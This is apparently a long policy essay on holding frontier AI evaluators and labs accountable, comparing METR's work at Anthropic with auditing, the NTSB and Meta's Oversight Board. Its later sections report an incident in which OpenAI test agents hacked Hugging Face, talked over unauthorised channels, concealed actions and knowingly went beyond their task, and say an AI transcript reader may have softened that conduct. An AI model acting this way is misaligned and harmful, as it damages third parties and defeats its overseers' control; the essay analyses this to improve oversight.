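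That is a warning against taking comfort from an evaluator's size. Investing News Network's *Accenture and Anthropic Partner to Build Team of Embedded Evaluators at Anthropic* carries Accenture's own statement that it earns about $70 billion a year from some 9,000 clients. The company could easily survive losing Anthropic, but the people who manage the relationship might find it more painful. (Accenture was once Arthur Andersen's consulting arm, though it had broken away before Enron fell.)

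Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. The act barred auditors from selling many other services to the companies they audit, required lead partners to rotate after five years, put independent directors in charge of appointing the auditor, and created a public board to inspect auditors. The accord has a similar committee of independent directors, but no equivalent of the ban on other services or the public board.

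Companies still pay their auditors, and the results are mixed. In 2023 the public board's staff found that in 46 per cent of the audits they reviewed, the auditor hadn't gathered enough evidence for its opinion. The board picks many audits because they are risky, so the rate across all audits may be lower. But the board does review auditors' work independently of both the company and the auditor, and no one does this for private AI evaluations.

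Financial audits also differ from AI evaluations in whom they serve. A company's shareholders generally want accurate accounts, so independent directors have a reason to hire a strict auditor on their behalf. An AI evaluation partly protects people who own no shares in the lab and might be harmed by a model that makes the lab's shareholders rich.

### Can competition make auditors better?

Andrew Freedman, chief executive of Fathom, makes the best-known case for a regulated market in AI assessment. In Scholl's summary, the government would set outcomes and licensed independent verification organisations (IVOs) would test labs against them, which would "insulate the facts" from political choices about coercion. Competition among the verifiers is meant to improve their methods.

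Keller Scholl, an independent policy analyst, thinks the scheme would reward the wrong kind of improvement. A lab that can choose its verifier will look for one that is fast, cheap and no stricter than the government's minimum. Customers won't necessarily object, because the victims of a disaster may be neither the lab's customers nor its owners. Penalties can be small as well as late. The accountants of the failed cryptocurrency exchange FTX paid a fine of just $745,000. Scholl also doesn't believe that technical facts stay out of politics, and he gives vaccines as an example.

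He also thinks that the obvious fix, assigning verifiers to labs at random, would defeat the purpose. It would stop labs from choosing lenient verifiers, but a verifier that gets the same work however well it performs has no commercial reason to innovate.

Scholl is right about a market in which labs choose their verifiers, but he goes too far in saying that private verification never makes sense when safety is the goal. The auditors in Gujarat were private, and they became much more accurate once plants stopped choosing and paying them. If a public body gave more work to verifiers whose findings held up under repeated tests, verifiers could still compete, but to satisfy that body rather than the lab. This would take expertise in government, which Freedman's plan partly aims to do without.

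Anthropic has proposed something similar. The Decoder reports that the company's framework for regulation would require large developers to hire an evaluator with no financial ties to them, under a system of rating and assignment meant to prevent "evaluator shopping". In November, Amodei (2026) listed embedded evaluators among five principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. A statute could keep an evaluator inside Anthropic even if the company changed its mind, which its present commitment can't do. Leicht expects a mandate to reduce capture because evaluators who no longer need an invitation can be less friendly, although he accepts that long familiarity would still create blind spots.

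### Meta's Oversight Board

Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, has tried harder than most companies to create an authority over itself. Its Oversight Board reviews decisions to remove or keep posts, and Meta has promised to follow the Board's rulings on those posts. Meta funds the Board through an irrevocable trust, so it can't punish an unwelcome ruling by taking the money back.

In *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board*, Board members Yoshino and Lemos (2026) recommend that AI labs adopt a similar design, with irrevocable funding, fixed terms for members and decisions published with reasons. They report more than 200 decisions and more than 300 non-binding recommendations, and say that Meta has adopted roughly 75 per cent of these recommendations in whole or in part. The Board made that count itself, and partial adoption can mean very little.

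The record does show that a company can create a body that rules against it and then obey the rulings for years. Users can appeal to the Board and anyone can read its reasons, so it gives people more ways to contest decisions and more public reasoning than any of the AI agreements. But most of its binding decisions, such as orders to restore a post, cost Meta almost nothing to obey. Holding back a new model could lose a lab billions of dollars and its lead over a competitor, so Meta's compliance with two hundred rulings on posts is weak evidence that a lab would obey an order that expensive.

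Meta also kept control of its most important rules. In January 2025 it announced the end of its fact-checking programme in the United States and loosened its rules on hateful speech. The Board later criticised Meta for announcing the changes hastily and without publishing any human-rights assessment, but it had no power to reverse them. An AI board with the same powers could block the release of one model but could not stop the lab from changing the standard for the next.

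Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust appoints a majority of the company's directors, who can replace the chief executive. This power is more important than power over individual decisions. Yoshino and Lemos call the trust innovative, but they object that its governing agreement is not public, its trustees serve only one-year terms, and shareholders keep little-understood powers to override it. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the trustees could win a serious conflict with shareholders.

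## Who holds the experts to account?

Outside evaluators choose which tests to run on a model and decide how worrying the results are. Most people who depend on those judgments couldn't check them even with all the evidence. Evaluators can be incompetent or biased, so somebody needs to be able to make them explain their judgments, and to act if the explanation is poor.

### Explaining, answering questions and facing consequences

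In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, Mark Bovens breaks accountability into steps. An actor explains its conduct to a forum, the person or body it answers to. The forum can then ask questions and pass judgment, and the actor may face consequences. Bovens insists on the last step because without it the actor is only supplying information. The consequences can be informal, such as a ruined reputation, and someone other than the forum can impose them. For example, an audit office that exposes waste usually leaves parliament to pressure the minister.

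Publishing a report therefore isn't accountability by itself, since nobody in particular can demand answers about it. The table applies the definition to a private evaluator, a government institute and an independent verification organisation (IVO) under the proposed FRONTIER Act.

| Overseer | Forum | What it has to explain | Available sanction |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR, a private evaluator | Its board and donors; a lab, under their agreement | Whatever its grants and agreements require | Donors can stop giving; the lab can end its access |
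| UK AI Security Institute | The minister, who answers to Parliament | Its work and spending | The minister can replace its leaders or change its remit |
| A licensed IVO | The Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security | Its methods, funding, ties to industry and findings | Loss of its licence |

METR's president, Chris Painter, has said that the organization is accountable to "the public and the public's well-being", according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* He may mean this sincerely, but no member of the public can penalize METR or make it answer a question. The lab being evaluated can penalize METR most quickly, and it also has the most reason to dislike a harsh finding.

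A government institute has a clearer line of responsibility, but Bovens warns of "the problem of many hands". Several people contribute to a decision, and some leave before its faults appear. Chris Fall resigned as head of the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in July 2026 after three months, Transformer reported in *DeepSeek’s boss made the case for export controls*. If a model the centre tested under Fall later caused harm, Congress would question a successor who had no part in the tests. Holding the current head responsible for everything at least gives Congress someone to question.

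The IVO comes closest to meeting Bovens's definition, because one public official could demand its records and put it out of business. But the official would still need a way to recognise when its work is bad.

### How can a non-expert judge an expert?

The philosopher Alvin Goldman asked in *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001) how a novice can decide whom to believe when experts disagree. The novice can check the experts' credentials and track records, see how many other experts agree with them, look for interests that might bias them, and watch how they argue. Frontier evaluation has no recognised qualification, so the novice can't use credentials and has to rely on the other four.

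Goldman thought that track records might be the best evidence of expertise. Someone who can't follow the calculations behind a predicted eclipse can still see whether it happens. Evaluators of frontier models make few predictions that a layperson can check this way. METR published its review of Anthropic's pilot report on sabotage risk only in October 2025, so the public has little more than a year of such reviews to judge.

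One recent forecast can be roughly checked. METR spent about eleven weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and concluded in November 2026 that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR's team hadn't expected a substantial acceleration, and Ryan Greenblatt, a member of its technical staff, had forecast a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year, according to the blogger Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. The miss counts against METR's forecasting, though publishing the result is evidence of its honesty. Neither fact helps much in predicting whether METR would catch a dangerous model.

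A novice can also learn something from an argument without understanding its premises. Goldman thinks an expert who answers each objection deserves somewhat more trust than one who keeps repeating the original claim, though a practised debater can fake this. The test works only if the experts argue in public and other specialists can see the evidence. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most useful for its November report. METR acknowledged that the public must trust its judgment more than is ideal.

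Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he defended them by saying that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster. Even if he is right, a professor of machine learning who reads the report is now nearly as dependent on METR's word as anyone else. METR tries to mark where its conclusions rest on non-public evidence, as it explains in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, so readers can at least see how much they are taking on trust.

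Agreement between experts is much weaker evidence if they don't reach their conclusions independently. Suppose that half of all models are safe, and that each of three evaluators passes 80 per cent of safe models and 20 per cent of dangerous ones. If all three pass a model and their mistakes are independent, the probability that it is safe is about 98 per cent. If the second and third evaluators copied the first, the probability is only 80 per cent. For evaluators who trained together, use the same tests and read the same papers, it will be somewhere in between, and an outsider can't easily tell where.

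### A small community with ties to the labs

The critic Gyges (2026) notes in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR has about 35 employees, while Anthropic has thousands. The six people METR has placed inside Anthropic are therefore about a sixth of METR's staff, and not all of the others evaluate models. Hiring is a bigger obstacle than money. Beth Barnes, METR's chief executive, said that it was struggling to hire enough researchers, even though in August 2026 it reported about $71 million in funding commitments from the previous six months, according to AI Engineer's *AI evaluation and safety research*. That is roughly $2 million per employee, though donors may pay it over several years.

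The labs hire from the same pool of experts as the organisations that oversee them. Hatheway (2026) writes in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* that nearly 70 per cent of new AI PhDs go straight into the private sector. Outside critics also join the labs. In *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment*, Hashim lists economists and philosophers who left universities for Anthropic or Google DeepMind in 2026, and a former White House adviser, Dean Ball, who joined OpenAI. An entry-level research economist at Anthropic earns nearly three times as much as a typical American professor of economics, philosophy or political science. People also move from the labs to oversight organisations, as Barnes did when she founded METR after working at OpenAI and DeepMind.

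An evaluator who hopes for a job at a lab has a reason to stay on good terms with it, even if the lab doesn't pay them now. Banning evaluators from taking jobs at labs might protect their independence, but it would also make evaluation a much less attractive career when there are already too few evaluators.

METR refuses payment from AI companies and donations from employees of frontier labs, but it uses large amounts of free computing credit from the companies it assesses. Its donors include the Audacious Project, a funding initiative housed at TED, and foundations such as Pew and Schmidt Sciences. The UK AI Security Institute also funds it, and the EU AI Office pays it for technical advice. These ties to government are harmless in most respects, but they make the three organisations less separate than they look. If METR and the British institute both judged a model safe, the public would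 not be getting two fully independent opinions.

Much of the other money comes from a few philanthropic sources. Epoch AI, a nonprofit that measures AI progress, lists a $22.7 million grant in October 2026 from Coefficient Giving, a large philanthropic funder. Gyges reports that Coefficient had earlier funded the organisation that METR split off from, and also funded a RAND Corporation programme that gave METR $10 million. Gyges suspects that the RAND money was always meant for METR, but admits having no proof. Coefficient's main backers are investors in Anthropic. Its former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, works at Anthropic and is married to the company's president.

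METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to lab employees and that it works from a research centre that also hosts lab staff. Gyges argues that an accountant with similar ties to a client would have to step aside.

METR's defenders can point out that few people without such a background could do the job. Labs' safety arguments increasingly depend on details of how they trained a model, and Barnes says METR needs people who might otherwise work at a lab to assess those arguments. METR also promises to disclose any conflict it can't remove. The best reply is that METR has found fault with a lab's claims. In May, METR (2026) concluded that an Anthropic report hadn't adequately supported its claim that the risk from automated research was very low. In November it said that Anthropic's public risk report from August had understated how fast the company's work was accelerating,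 as KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports.

Those findings are good evidence against simple favouritism but weaker evidence against a shared blind spot. Many people at METR and Anthropic believe that AI is becoming very powerful and very dangerous, and a finding of rapid acceleration fits what both already thought likely in the long run. McCandlish said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. Harsh findings can't test assumptions that the evaluator and the lab share. Testing those would mean giving METR's data to competent people who start from different assumptions, perhaps economists or software engineers who doubt that progress is so fast.

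Some checks don't need such deep access. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) trained small neural networks to act as auditors and varied how much of a model's internals the auditor could access, how many queries it could make, and how large it was. More queries and a larger auditor helped more than internal access for measuring whether a classifier treated two groups differently. Internal access was decisive for detecting whether a developer had substituted the response to a different input. For detecting lies by language models, access to a single internal layer gave most of the benefit.

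A broad group of university researchers could therefore check a lab's claims about bias fairly well from outside, but would struggle to catch a lab that doctored its evidence. The experiments used small classifiers and four openly available language models, so the results could differ for a frontier model.

### Leaving the aims to citizens

Goldman's tests are demanding for ordinary people, and the political philosopher Thomas Christiano would ask less of them. In *The Rule of the Many* (1996) he proposes a division of labour in which citizens choose the aims of society, while politicians, officials and experts work out how to achieve them. A voter can want cheap electricity and clean air without knowing how to design a power station. For AI, voters might decide how much danger they would accept for faster medical research, and evaluators would find out whether a particular model stayed within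 that limit.

Citizens still need some assurance that the experts are pursuing the citizens' aims and not their own. In *Rational Deliberation among Experts and Citizens* (2012), Christiano argues that overlapping understanding can help provide it. A biologist can explain a finding to a doctor, who can explain it to a health official, who can explain it to a legislator. No one understands everything, but each listener knows enough to question the explanation. Competing parties and interest groups also have a motive to expose experts who serve somebody else's aims.

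This chain of accountability is weak for frontier AI. Few legislators employ anyone who could question an evaluator's account of how a model behaved in training, and the specialists who could help them often work for the labs or hope to. No legislature has turned a public aim into a limit that evaluators could apply, so evaluators make some of the value judgments themselves. Christiano also expects the expert community to screen out clearly mistaken theories. It can do this much better for vaccines than for AI, where leading researchers disagree about whether catastrophe is a serious possibility.

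### Testing under a secret framework

Even a good chain of understanding breaks if nobody outside the government can see what the experts are doing. Executive Order 14,409, from June 2026, told a group led by the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals-intelligence agency, to write a framework for testing frontier models. Labs would give the government access for up to thirty days before release. De Mooy (2026) reports in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* that the order doesn't require the group to disclose how it assesses models, and that by early August, when the framework was due, the White House was saying it would keep the whole framework secret.

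Participation is formally voluntary. De Mooy thinks labs have cooperated mainly because resisting would hurt them more, and the restrictions on Anthropic and OpenAI that summer gave them reason to think so. She adds that the administration reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments a few days after the president signed the order. About 100 organisations had received early access to restricted models, under criteria that the government had not published.

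Some of the secrecy is easy to justify. Publishing certain findings would help attackers, and a lab that knew the exact test questions could train its model to pass them. But these reasons don't justify hiding the rules for choosing which models to test, the length of a review or its outcome. De Mooy wants all of that made public, with only specific technical findings kept secret.

Export controls on encryption are a useful precedent for publishing the criteria that trigger a review. For decades the government published the key lengths that triggered one but kept its methods of assessment classified, so companies could tell in advance what they had to do. For AI, the trigger might be a certain amount of training computation or a certain level of hacking ability. A fixed computation threshold would be easy to check, but companies could easily evade it by training just below it, so the agency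 would need to update the threshold and look for dangerous abilities as well. Publishing the criteria would let people debate whether the rules are sensible, but it wouldn't show them whether officials apply the rules honestly.

Legislators with access to secrets could look into that, and unlike the NSA's staff, they answer to voters. But they can't tell voters what they find. In 2011 Senator Ron Wyden, a member of the intelligence committee, warned that Americans would be angry to learn how their government was interpreting the Patriot Act, though he couldn't legally explain why. The public found out two years later, when Edward Snowden leaked documents showing that the NSA was collecting the phone records of millions of people.

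An inspector general, an official who investigates an agency from within, has a professional staff and more time than a senator. The NSA already has one. An inspector general could find out whether officials had put a company on the access list as a favour, and report it to Congress. Inspectors do this best when an agency has written rules they can check its conduct against, and they need to be safe from dismissal. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed about seventeen of them without giving Congress the notice the law requires. A federal judge later ruled the dismissals unlawful but didn't reinstate anyone.

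Publishing results after a delay works for secrets that go out of date. The Federal Reserve releases transcripts of its interest-rate meetings after about five years, when they can no longer move markets. A method of attacking software might be safe to publish a few months after the developer fixed the flaw, but instructions for making a pathogen would stay dangerous. Delayed publication would also do little for a company whose product had already missed its market.

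A second reviewer with the same evidence can check whether the testers' technical judgment was good, which none of these remedies does. In March, METR (2026) published a review of Anthropic's report on the sabotage risk from one of its models. METR had read the unredacted report, and its review covered what Anthropic had removed from the public version. Similarly, a second government team could repeat some of the NSA's tests and publish only whether it agreed. But if both teams had learned their methods from the same people, their agreement would add little evidence that the NSA's judgment was good.

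The government could publish its criteria, the length of each review and the outcome almost at once, with very little risk to security. A second reviewer would cost more and take longer to arrange, but without one the public would be trusting a single team that never has to show anyone how it reached its conclusions.

### Inspecting the auditors

Financial auditors pose the same problem. Investors can't see a company's private records, so they can't tell whether its auditor did a proper job. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which Congress created after the Enron scandal, inspects auditors of American public companies. It inspects firms with more than 100 such clients every year and the others at least once every three years.

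The inspectors select some of a firm's audits, often risky ones. They read the working papers and question the staff to check whether the auditor had gathered enough evidence for its opinion, but they don't repeat the whole audit. They also examine the firm itself, including how it promotes partners, guards its independence and decides which clients to accept.

In 2024 the inspectors judged that auditors had lacked sufficient evidence in 39 per cent of the audits they reviewed, a smaller share than in 2023. The rate for the four largest firms was 20 per cent. Such a failure means that the auditor hadn't done enough to vouch for the company's accounts, which may still have been accurate.

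The board publishes these failures without naming the clients. It keeps its criticisms of a firm's internal controls private for twelve months and publishes them only if the firm doesn't fix the problems. This gives the firm a strong reason to improve, but investors may keep relying for a year on an auditor the board knows is badly run.

For serious misconduct, the board can fine a firm, bar individuals from auditing public companies, or cancel the firm's registration, which ends its right to do such work. In 2024 the board imposed its largest fine, $25 million, on KPMG's Dutch firm after hundreds of staff had cheated on training exams.

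Some evidence suggests that inspection makes auditors stricter. *Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?* (Lamoreaux, 2016) compared auditors outside the United States whom the board could inspect with auditors in countries that refused to let its inspectors in. Those the board could inspect were more likely to warn that a client might fail and to report weaknesses in its financial controls. Countries that kept inspectors out may have differed in other ways too, so the comparison is weaker evidence than an experiment.

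The board has had its own trouble with staff who move to the firms they inspect. KPMG hired people from the board who brought, or later obtained, confidential lists of the audits that inspectors were about to examine. The firm used the lists to improve its files before the inspections. In 2019 it paid a $50 million penalty to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) for this and for cheating on exams.

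The SEC also oversees the board. It appoints the members, approves the budget and rules, and hears appeals from firms the board has punished. Since a Supreme Court decision in 2010, it has been able to dismiss members without showing cause. The SEC in turn answers to Congress. This chain gives every inspector a superior who can ask questions, but it exposes the board to politics. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have abolished the board and moved its work to the SEC, though the provision didn't become law.

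A similar board for AI evaluators couldn't yet do everything the PCAOB does, because AI evaluators don't have the detailed standards that accountants have for what counts as enough evidence. The board would also have to hire from the same small pool as METR and the labs. But it could already check whether an evaluator had disclosed its conflicts, kept records of its tests, reported the results it actually obtained and protected the lab's secrets.

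The last of these matters more as evaluators get deeper access. In August, METR (2026) chose to disclose that attackers had stolen one of its keys to public AI models in March and probed its systems in May. It investigated with security consultants and believes the attackers reached nothing sensitive. In an account of how it protects confidential information, METR (2026) also says it commissions security tests and audits at least annually. A less scrupulous evaluator could have kept quiet about both incidents, but an inspector with a right to see its records might have found out.

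## Who may investigate after an incident?

In July 2026, about 700 AI agents that OpenAI was testing took part in the attack on Hugging Face's computer systems. No American agency has the job of finding out why an AI system did something like this. OpenAI therefore chose the outside investigators and agreed with them in advance which questions they would answer, which an airline cannot do after a crash.

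### How the NTSB investigates a crash

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates aircraft accidents in the United States, along with major accidents on railways, roads, pipelines and at sea. It began inside the Department of Transportation, which writes and enforces safety rules. Congress made it fully independent in 1974 because investigators may have to criticise the department. The president nominates the board's five members, the Senate confirms them, and no more than three may belong to the same party.

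An aircraft accident automatically triggers an investigation. The operator must notify the investigation board immediately and preserve the wreckage and flight recorders. Legislators made this process automatic before anyone knew which companies would be investigated, so neither an airline nor a politician friendly to it can decide that the public doesn't need to know.

The board's investigators can enter the site, take parts away for testing and copy the company's records. If the company refuses, the board can issue a subpoena and ask a court to enforce it. Without these powers, the board would see only what the company offered, and its findings could hardly be more reliable than the company's own account.

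The board can't employ an expert on every engine, so it asks the manufacturer, the airline and the unions to lend it engineers. These organizations, called "parties", help collect the facts and may propose conclusions, but they can't send lawyers or insurers, write the analysis or vote on the cause. This gives a company a fair chance to correct mistakes, but it also puts its employees close to the evidence. Lebow, Sarsfield and colleagues warned in *Safety in the Skies* (1999), a RAND Corporation study, that a party facing large lawsuits has a conflict of interest. The board can at least discipline a party. In 2024, it cut off Boeing's access to information from an investigation after a Boeing executive gave reporters non-public details about the panel that had blown off a 737 in flight.

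The members vote on the "probable cause" of an accident but don't decide who is legally at fault, and federal law keeps their report out of lawsuits for damages. A mechanic who made a mistake has less reason to hide it from an investigator who can't punish him. If the need for justification grows with the interests at stake, as Scharpf argues, a board that can't fine a company or ground its aircraft also needs less justification than a regulator does.

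The board can only recommend changes, but the Secretary of Transportation has to answer a recommendation within 90 days and explain any refusal. For decades the board has wanted children under two to have their own restraints on aircraft. The Federal Aviation Administration has declined to require them, reasoning that the cost of an extra ticket would push some families to drive, which is more dangerous. The choice involves weighing lives, money and convenience, and it stays with an agency that answers to elected politicians.

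### The Cyber Safety Review Board

The United States has tried to copy this model for computer security. In 2021, President Biden ordered the creation of a Cyber Safety Review Board. Its members, about fifteen people from government agencies and technology companies, kept their ordinary jobs. The board couldn't issue subpoenas.

The board still produced one very tough report. In 2023 Chinese hackers read senior American officials' email, which Microsoft hosted. In 2024 the board concluded that Microsoft could have prevented the intrusion and that its security culture was inadequate. Microsoft had cooperated, and its president told Congress that the company accepted responsibility for every issue in the report. A voluntary inquiry can therefore criticise a powerful company and be taken seriously, at least when refusing to cooperate would look worse for the company than cooperating.

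The board depended just as heavily on the government's goodwill. The Department of Homeland Security's draft *A Bill to Establish the Cyber Safety Review Board* (2023) would have established the board in law, but Congress never passed it. In January 2025 the Trump administration dismissed the members while they were investigating how Chinese hackers had entered American telephone networks, and they never published their findings.

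An elected government should be able to close an agency, and revocability is one of the tests of a legitimate overseer. But in this case an administration ended a live investigation without a vote in Congress. A statute would keep a new board in existence and require somebody to finish the report, but it wouldn't make the board entirely safe, since President Trump also removed an NTSB member in May 2025.

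### An inquiry on OpenAI's terms

Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked METR and the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research to analyse the July attack on Hugging Face. Their 91-page account came out on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI's own. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe the terms of the investigation in detail in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*.

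The team had only three members. OpenAI first offered them two days on its premises, then invited them back twice, for a total of six days between late July and mid-August. They took no fee but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models to analyse the records.

OpenAI set the period under investigation as 26 June to 13 July. Almost everything the investigators read dated from 7 July or later. Agents had been using unauthorised channels to communicate in training since May, and they went on to compromise more of OpenAI's own systems after 13 July, but both were out of scope. OpenAI chose the end date because the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face took place that day, and the investigators' evidence supports this. That end date is sensible for a history of one break-in but poor for finding out how much trouble the agents caused.

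OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions to examine: which models took part, what instructions the agents had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, how they worked together, and whether the test had encouraged the behaviour. OpenAI added the last question. The investigators could not examine whether the attack belonged to a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, or how training had produced the behaviour. They also could not examine OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation or its planned repairs.

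One excluded matter is what OpenAI knew at the time. *AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework* (Freedman and Hadfield, 2026) reports that both OpenAI and Hugging Face noticed suspicious activity.

According to Fortune, OpenAI later reported that it didn't know its agents were hacking Hugging Face. Both accounts could be true if OpenAI saw odd activity but didn't recognise it as hacking. An investigator with a subpoena could check the company's alerts and messages, which Wijk and colleagues had no authority to do.

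### How the outsiders improved the evidence

The investigators began with about 80 transcripts, which record what individual agents did and how they reasoned, and soon received about 200 more. OpenAI had selected them by searching for signs of the intrusion. On 3 August the investigators proposed a broader set, but OpenAI said assembling it would take substantial extra time.

The investigators then tested how much they were missing. They took a random sample of the messages that agents had sent one another and searched the transcripts for the agents that had written them. Of 15 messages about the attack on Hugging Face, they could trace only three. OpenAI repeated the check on a larger sample and estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30 per cent of the activity. It then provided a much fuller set, bringing the total to about 1,300. The investigators repeated their test and could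 link 99 of 100 sampled messages to an agent in the set.

This is the best evidence that the outsiders made a difference. Without their test, the published account might have been based on less than a third of the relevant activity. But the outsiders got the missing transcripts because OpenAI agreed to hand them over, and a lab with more to hide could have refused.

OpenAI had deactivated the internal research model that ran about 95 per cent of the agents in the attack, so the investigators couldn't question it or reproduce its behaviour. OpenAI had also replaced a system on 6 July, after an earlier security problem, which erased messages that agents had left there. It may have had good security reasons for both steps, but it should still have to explain them, as an airline would if it scrapped an engine before investigators arrived.

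Three people couldn't read 1,300 very long transcripts in six days, so they relied mainly on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, to read them. About 5 per cent of the attacking agents ran on the same model. Wijk and colleagues found that Sol tended to adopt the point of view of the agents in the transcripts, and in one case it didn't make clear that an agent's conduct was malicious and deceptive. They saw no sign that Sol was deliberately lying but weren't confident that they would have caught it.

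OpenAI commented on several drafts over more than three weeks. It could remove any non-public information except the general scope and terms of the work, and it limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to thirty. The investigators changed the report's structure, emphasis and tone in response to OpenAI's comments. They state at the top of the report that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they note it.

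They also disclose that they worried a report that hurt OpenAI might discourage other labs from inviting outsiders in. They say this affected some judgement calls in drafting and editing, but they stand by their conclusions. NTSB investigators don't have this worry, because they don't need Boeing's invitation to investigate a crash.

### Was the inquiry legitimate?

The inquiry does best on public reasons. Wijk and colleagues explain their methods, publish the questions they couldn't answer and estimate what was missing. It also does fairly well on performance, because OpenAI working alone might never have measured the gap in the transcripts. A bounded mandate is supposed to protect other people from the overseer. This mandate had clear limits, but OpenAI helped to set them, and they mostly protected OpenAI.

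The inquiry fails on authorisation. OpenAI's consent justified the investigators' access, but it could not authorise them to represent Hugging Face or the public. No public body could require them to defend their findings or change their terms. OpenAI could contest every draft before publication, and the process the investigators describe gave nobody else an equivalent right.

A commenter on the LessWrong page *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior reasoning* argued that nobody should call the report independent, because OpenAI had editorial control. The commenter praised the investigators and wanted the law to require much stronger access after a serious incident. Another commenter pointed out that OpenAI had twice let the investigators return for more data.

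The first commenter is right about the terms of the inquiry but goes too far about its result. The report contains findings that OpenAI had little reason to welcome, including that agents often recognised that they were acting outside their task and carried on. Publishing research needs little democratic authority, so the inquiry was legitimate as research done with a lab's permission. Treating it as the official account would be a mistake, because the company under investigation had too much influence over what that account could include.

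### Who else can demand answers?

Congress, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), California's attorney general and the United Nations' scientific panel on AI have all claimed some role in investigating the labs, but their powers to obtain evidence differ greatly.

A congressional committee can subpoena documents and make executives testify, often in public. If a company refuses, the chamber can hold it in contempt or go to court, although a court fight may take years. The inquiry must serve some legislative purpose, and Congress can't convict anyone of a crime. Lau and colleagues report that after the November elections gave Democrats both chambers, Senator Ed Markey joked that officials would have to "plant new forests for all of the subpoenas". *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation* (Johnson, 2026) describes House Democrats' plans to investigate AI firms over hacks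 by the firms' agents, while Republicans complained that the government wasn't enforcing existing laws.

Congress has the strongest claim to authorisation, since voters choose its members, but it is less suited to establishing what caused an incident. Members gain more from a memorable exchange with a chief executive than from spending six weeks reading transcripts, and the majority party decides which witnesses to call. Lau and colleagues also report that some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against a special panel on AI to protect their own committees' jurisdiction.

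The FTC can ask a court to enforce its demands for documents and testimony, and its staff are better placed than a committee to work through the evidence. But they generally work in private, and the legal question is usually whether a company treated people unfairly or deceived them. The FTC could find that a lab had made false promises about security without learning why its model attacked somebody. If the case ended in a settlement, the public might see the company's new obligations but only a short account of the facts.

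California's attorney general can subpoena records before deciding whether to sue, and in a lawsuit can question executives under oath. The attorney general also enforces the incident-reporting duties in SB 53 and supervises charities in the state, which matters because a nonprofit foundation controls OpenAI. These powers are strong, and Californians elect the official who holds them. Like the FTC, though, the attorney general must look for a breach of law, and a dangerous failure may not involve one.

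The UN General Assembly created its panel in August 2025, with forty experts who assess published evidence on AI. The panel has the most international mandate of the four, which is valuable when an incident crosses borders, as it did when OpenAI's agents reached an Australian government portal. But the panel has no power to compel anyone, so it couldn't make OpenAI hand over any transcripts. METR, by contrast, had the transcripts but no public mandate.

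### Three bills

None of these bodies exists mainly to find out why an AI system went wrong. Three bills from 2026 would each fill part of that gap.

Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Incident Reporting Act on 25 June, before the attack on Hugging Face. Under the bill, developers of designated models would have seven days to tell the Commerce Department about dangerous activity (PYMNTS, *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity*, 2026). Their reports would cover, among other things, theft of a model, attempts to evade human oversight or resist shutdown, and abilities that could help someone attack critical infrastructure (Gladewater Mirror, *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence*).

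Markey's bill followed on 24 September. It would create a federal board to investigate AI-driven attacks and failures of oversight at companies such as OpenAI (Johnson, 2026, *New bill would create federal investigative body for AI-driven hacks*). The board would have subpoena power and publish its findings, according to ExecutiveGov. The president would appoint its five members and the Senate would confirm them (SC Media, *New bill proposes federal board to investigate AI-driven cyberattacks*).

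Representatives Morgan Luttrell, a Republican, and Ritchie Torres, a Democrat, introduced the ROOT CAUSE Act on 18 November. The bill would create a board inside the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, to review major cyber incidents, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *US Lawmakers Propose CISA Board to Review Major Cyber Incidents*. The board would set out causes and recommendations but could not regulate. It would also have to publish its criteria for selecting incidents, according to ExecutiveGov's *House Republicans Introduce Bills to Address AI Cyberthreats*.

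| | Moran's bill | Markey's bill | ROOT CAUSE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who acts | Commerce Department | New five-member board | New board inside CISA |
| What starts the process | A developer discovers dangerous activity | A major cyber incident or near miss | A majority vote of the board |
| Power over evidence | Developers must report and later add to the report | Subpoena | Rules on access to information |
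| Who learns the result | Commerce; congressional leaders within 48 hours in the gravest cases | The public | Congress, through regular oversight |

Moran's bill has the best trigger because it would cover warning signs too, while California's reporting law mostly applies only after serious harm. The bill would probably have covered the behaviour behind the July attack. For that, the Commerce Department would have to designate unreleased models too, because most of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to sell.

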